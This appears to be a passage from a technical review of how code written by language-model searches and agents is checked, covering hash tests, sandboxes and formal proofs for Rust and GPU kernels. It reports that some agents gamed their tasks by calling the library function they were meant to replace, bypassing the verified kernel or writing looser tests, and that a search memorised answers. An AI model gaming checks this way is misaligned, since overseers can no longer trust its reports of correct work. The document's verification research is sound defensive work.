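Datadog lets the model write Rust that uses arrays and stored data, but limits what the finished program can access. Chen and Nalla describe a pipeline that optimises Unicron, a service that continuously computes totals and averages from customers' monitoring data. The pipeline puts new code into the running service without human review.

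The pipeline first builds one customer's settings into the function as constants. A language model then proposes faster versions, which the pipeline compiles to WebAssembly, a portable code format that can run in isolation from the program around it. The server divides incoming messages into two sets and gives the search only one. It runs each candidate on the held-back messages and computes a hash of the output, a short fingerprint that changes if the output does. If the hash differs from the original function's, the server rejects the candidate. This would catch a program that had stored the answers to the messages the search was given, as BitsEvolve did with the 42nd Fibonacci number.

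The pipeline also uses Verus, a tool that proves properties of Rust code, to show, for example, that decoding a number cannot overflow and that memory accesses are valid. These proofs cover the decoding libraries that the evolved code calls, not the evolved code itself. Rust's ordinary checks protect the evolved code only where it avoids `unsafe`.

The sandbox prevents the evolved code from accessing the server's memory or making system calls unless the server explicitly allows it. An invalid write therefore can't corrupt the rest of the server. But the sandbox doesn't separate the arrays within the module's own memory, so a write past the end of one array could still change another. The sandbox also doesn't stop the module from returning a wrong total. The main defence against that is the hash comparison, which covers only the messages that arrived while the candidate was being tested.

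The pipeline tests whether the new function gives the same results as the old one, but doesn't prove that it always does. This property is important, so Chen and Nalla overstate their case when they argue that full autonomy is possible here because a machine can check every property they care about.

Throughput rose from 7,106 to 26,263 messages per second on one workload, a 270% improvement, and a second workload improved by 541%. The baseline was a general function that has to work for every customer. On the first workload, building in the customer's settings raised throughput by 44.5% and the search raised it by a further 155%, which multiply to about 3.7 times the original speed. Much of the search's gain came from a better algorithm, which found the right filter with a single table lookup instead of comparing each data point with all 100 of the customer's filters.

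Rust's standard hash table isn't available inside the sandbox, so the model had to find a substitute. The engineers also had to avoid copying whole messages into the module's memory. The reported throughput already accounts for any time the sandbox adds.

### Proving memory safety and race freedom

A program can safely skip a runtime check if a proof shows that the condition it tests always holds. For parallel code, proof tools often track permissions. A thread needs the full permission, counted as 1, to write to a memory location, but any fraction above zero is enough to read it. The permissions for one location never add up to more than 1, so while one thread can write there, no other thread can read or write, which rules out data races. Permissions cover only valid memory, so the proof also fails if the code could make an out-of-bounds access.

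Barriers let threads exchange permissions. For example, a thread might fill its own slot of shared memory and then read its neighbour's. It starts with full permission for its own slot and swaps this for read permissions at the barrier. If a search deletes the barrier, the thread never gets permission to read its neighbour's slot, so the verifier rejects the read even if every test passes.

Kuiper, the language that Martínez and Sorensen use, builds this accounting into the code that the model writes. Its types also record facts such as matrix dimensions. Once the verifier accepts a kernel, Kuiper translates it into CUDA. With some human guidance, coding agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 wrote verified kernels for all 100 tasks in Level 1 of KernelBench, which consists of single operations such as softmax and matrix multiplication. The agents first wrote a kernel that passed the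 benchmark's tests, then added a specification and a proof, using the verifier's error messages to correct mistakes.

*ProofWright* (Chatterjee, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2025) adds proofs to ordinary CUDA code that a model has already written. An agent annotates each kernel with the permissions each thread needs, and a verifier called VerCors checks the annotations. ProofWright proved memory safety and race freedom for 74 of the kernels that Claude Sonnet 4 had written for the same 100 tasks, taking about three minutes per kernel on average. The agent verified no kernels without a reference text on VerCors and a guide built up from earlier successes.

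The two results are hard to compare because Kuiper's agents could write each kernel in a form that was easy to prove, whereas ProofWright had to verify the kernels it received.

A kernel can be safe even if the verifier fails to prove it. In 17 of ProofWright's 26 failures, the underlying solver was unstable, so a small change to a program could decide whether the proof succeeded. One correct matrix multiplication failed because its loop added four products at a time, and it passed when two of the four were removed. Adding several products at a time is ordinary loop unrolling, so a search that rejected every kernel this verifier couldn't prove might discard some of its best safe candidates.

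A successful proof may also depend on conditions that the caller must meet. ProofWright's agent works out these conditions, such as array sizes or the number of threads in a block, and the kernel is safe only if they hold. If a kernel had lost its bounds check, the agent might still get a proof by requiring an array length that is a multiple of the block size. This assumption would be unchecked, but it would be stated explicitly. VerCors can check that a calling program meets the conditions if it has that program's code.

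Chatterjee and colleagues' main example shows how much can depend on these conditions. GPT-4.1 wrote a kernel with a race that appears only when the input length is not a multiple of four. According to the code they print, the race also requires blocks of one or two threads, which hardly anyone would use. A condition on the block size would make the kernel safe.

### Proving that the answer is right

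A kernel that does nothing is memory-safe, so a search also requires some assurance that its programs are correct. Rounding makes correctness difficult to establish, because two correct kernels can give slightly different results.

Kuiper deals with this by relating each floating-point number to the exact real number it stands for. If x approximates r and y approximates s, the verifier accepts that

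x + y ≈ r + s

The sum on the left includes rounding, and the sum on the right is exact. A kernel meets its specification if its output approximates the specified formula in this sense. Most of the 100 kernels have this kind of specification. The others, 14 according to the paper's main text and 22 according to its appendix, must match the specified result exactly.

The relation doesn't limit the size of the error. The textbook matrix multiplication that failed KernelBench's test meets the same specification as the version that adds more carefully and comes much closer to the reference. So this kind of proof doesn't replace a test of numerical accuracy.

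ProofWright proved the output correct for only 14 of the 100 kernels, all simple operations in which each thread computes one output. One step also relied on a language model to translate the mathematical specification into VerCors annotations, which the researchers checked by hand.

Volta, a tool by Driscoll and colleagues, compares an optimised kernel with a simple one. It runs both on symbols in place of numbers and so obtains a formula for every output. It then decides whether the two formulas are equal, treating all numbers as exact. For example, a faster version of softmax first subtracts the largest input, M, from every input, so that the exponentials can't become too large. Volta can prove that this makes no difference:

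exp(xᵢ − M) / Σ exp(xⱼ − M) = exp(xᵢ) / Σ exp(xⱼ)

While it runs a kernel, Volta also records which threads have used each memory location since they last synchronised. If two threads use the same location without synchronising and at least one of them writes to it, Volta reports a race. Volta follows only one order of execution, but Driscoll and colleagues prove that if it finds no race or deadlock in that order, every other order gives the same result. Tests can't guarantee this for orders that didn't occur while they ran.

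Volta works on kernels that are already fast. It verified three matrix multiplication kernels by Claude Code and a convolution kernel that a language model had optimised over 13 rounds to run about 1.8 times as fast as PyTorch's version. Each comparison took less than three minutes. Volta rejected three kernels from an Nvidia tutorial that, like GEVO's version of `lud`, relied on the threads of a warp running in lockstep. It also detects reads past the end of an array for which the GPU returns zeros and reports no error.

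To make this possible, Volta accepts only kernels whose array sizes are fixed in advance and whose branches and memory addresses don't depend on the data. It can't handle square roots or the separate copying units of recent GPUs. A proof covers every input value but only one size, so a search that reuses a kernel at a new size would need another proof.

Volta also normally compares only the first block of threads in each kernel, on the assumption that the others behave the same way. This is a serious gap for catching deleted bounds checks. When an array doesn't fill its blocks exactly, the surplus threads that a line such as `if (i < n)` is meant to stop are usually in the last block. Volta could check that block as well, but this would take longer.

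### What a proof depends on

A proof is only as useful as its specification. If the specification requires only memory safety, an agent can satisfy it with a kernel that computes nothing useful. Martínez and Sorensen therefore had people review each specification. They consider this easier than reviewing kernels, because specifications are short and many kernels can share one.

Early on, some of their agents also submitted programs that called the PyTorch function they were supposed to replace, or CUDA code that bypassed the verified kernel. Others wrote their own tests with looser tolerances. The researchers explicitly banned these methods, required the benchmark's original test, and sometimes had another agent look for suspicious solutions.

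Kuiper has a command, `admit`, that makes the verifier accept a statement without proof. Agents could use it while drafting, but the researchers searched each finished kernel for it. For now, the verifier also accepts without proof a few statements about which parts of the GPU can see which data.

Users also have to trust the verifier, the translation into CUDA, Nvidia's compiler and the hardware. A bug in any of these could make a proof worthless in practice. Still, all kernels share these tools, so fixing a bug in one benefits every kernel, whereas every new kernel needs its own tests.

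### The speed of verified kernels

Martínez and Sorensen acknowledge that their 100 kernels can't yet compete with hand-tuned CUDA. The proofs don't slow the kernels down, since Kuiper adds no work at runtime. Earlier matrix multiplications in Kuiper ran as fast as their handwritten equivalents, and some were competitive with Nvidia's library.

The more likely cause is that the agents built the kernels by combining general parts that already had proofs. A typical new kernel therefore needed only 60 to 150 lines. To calculate a mean squared error, for example, one part squares the differences, another adds them up, and a final step divides by their number. Each part has to write its results to memory before the next can read them. A hand-tuned kernel would usually combine the steps to avoid these intermediate writes, but it would be harder to prove correct because the proof would have to cover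 all the steps together.

The fastest kernels also use hardware features that Kuiper doesn't support. In *RESOLVE*, Vedadi Gargary, Ebner and colleagues (2026) combine tests with proofs to cover such kernels. They first run a kernel repeatedly, delaying some of its threads, and require identical memory contents every time. An agent then rewrites both the kernel and a trusted reference with as little parallelism as possible. Each rewrite must match its original bit for bit on every test. Finally, agents translate both rewrites into Kuiper, test the translations in the same way, and prove that they meet a single specification that comes from the reference alone.

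The researchers took 14 optimised KernelBench kernels through the whole process, and 11 passed. Of the other three, two used operations that Kuiper lacked, and one replaced the exponential with an approximation, so its formula really was different. The process took a median of 143 minutes per kernel, compared with about three for ProofWright's safety proofs. It is too slow to run on every candidate in a search but could be reasonable for the winner.

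The proof applies to the rewritten kernel, and only tests check that this kernel matches the fast one. If the fast kernel read past the end of an array and then ignored the value, the rewritten version could still match it, and the proof would succeed. The guarantee is therefore weaker than Kuiper's, but it extends to kernels that Kuiper can't verify directly, including versions of a common language-model component that run up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch.

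The first stage is useful even without a proof. Vedadi Gargary and colleagues had an agent plant synchronisation faults in kernels, and 143 of the faulty versions ran. Their test caught 92, and repeating the run was enough to catch 90 of those. In 28 of the 51 it missed, the fault never changed the output, and in three it was in code that never ran. The other 20 involved threads in the same warp, which the tool could not delay separately. GEVO's edits to `lud` and ADEPT were of this last type, so this method might not have caught them.

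The test also found four previously unknown problems, at least two of them clear bugs, in kernels that run an entire AI model in a single launch. All four involved different blocks sharing the GPU's main memory, which Racecheck doesn't cover. Agents repaired the kernels, and three of the four repairs changed performance by less than 2%.
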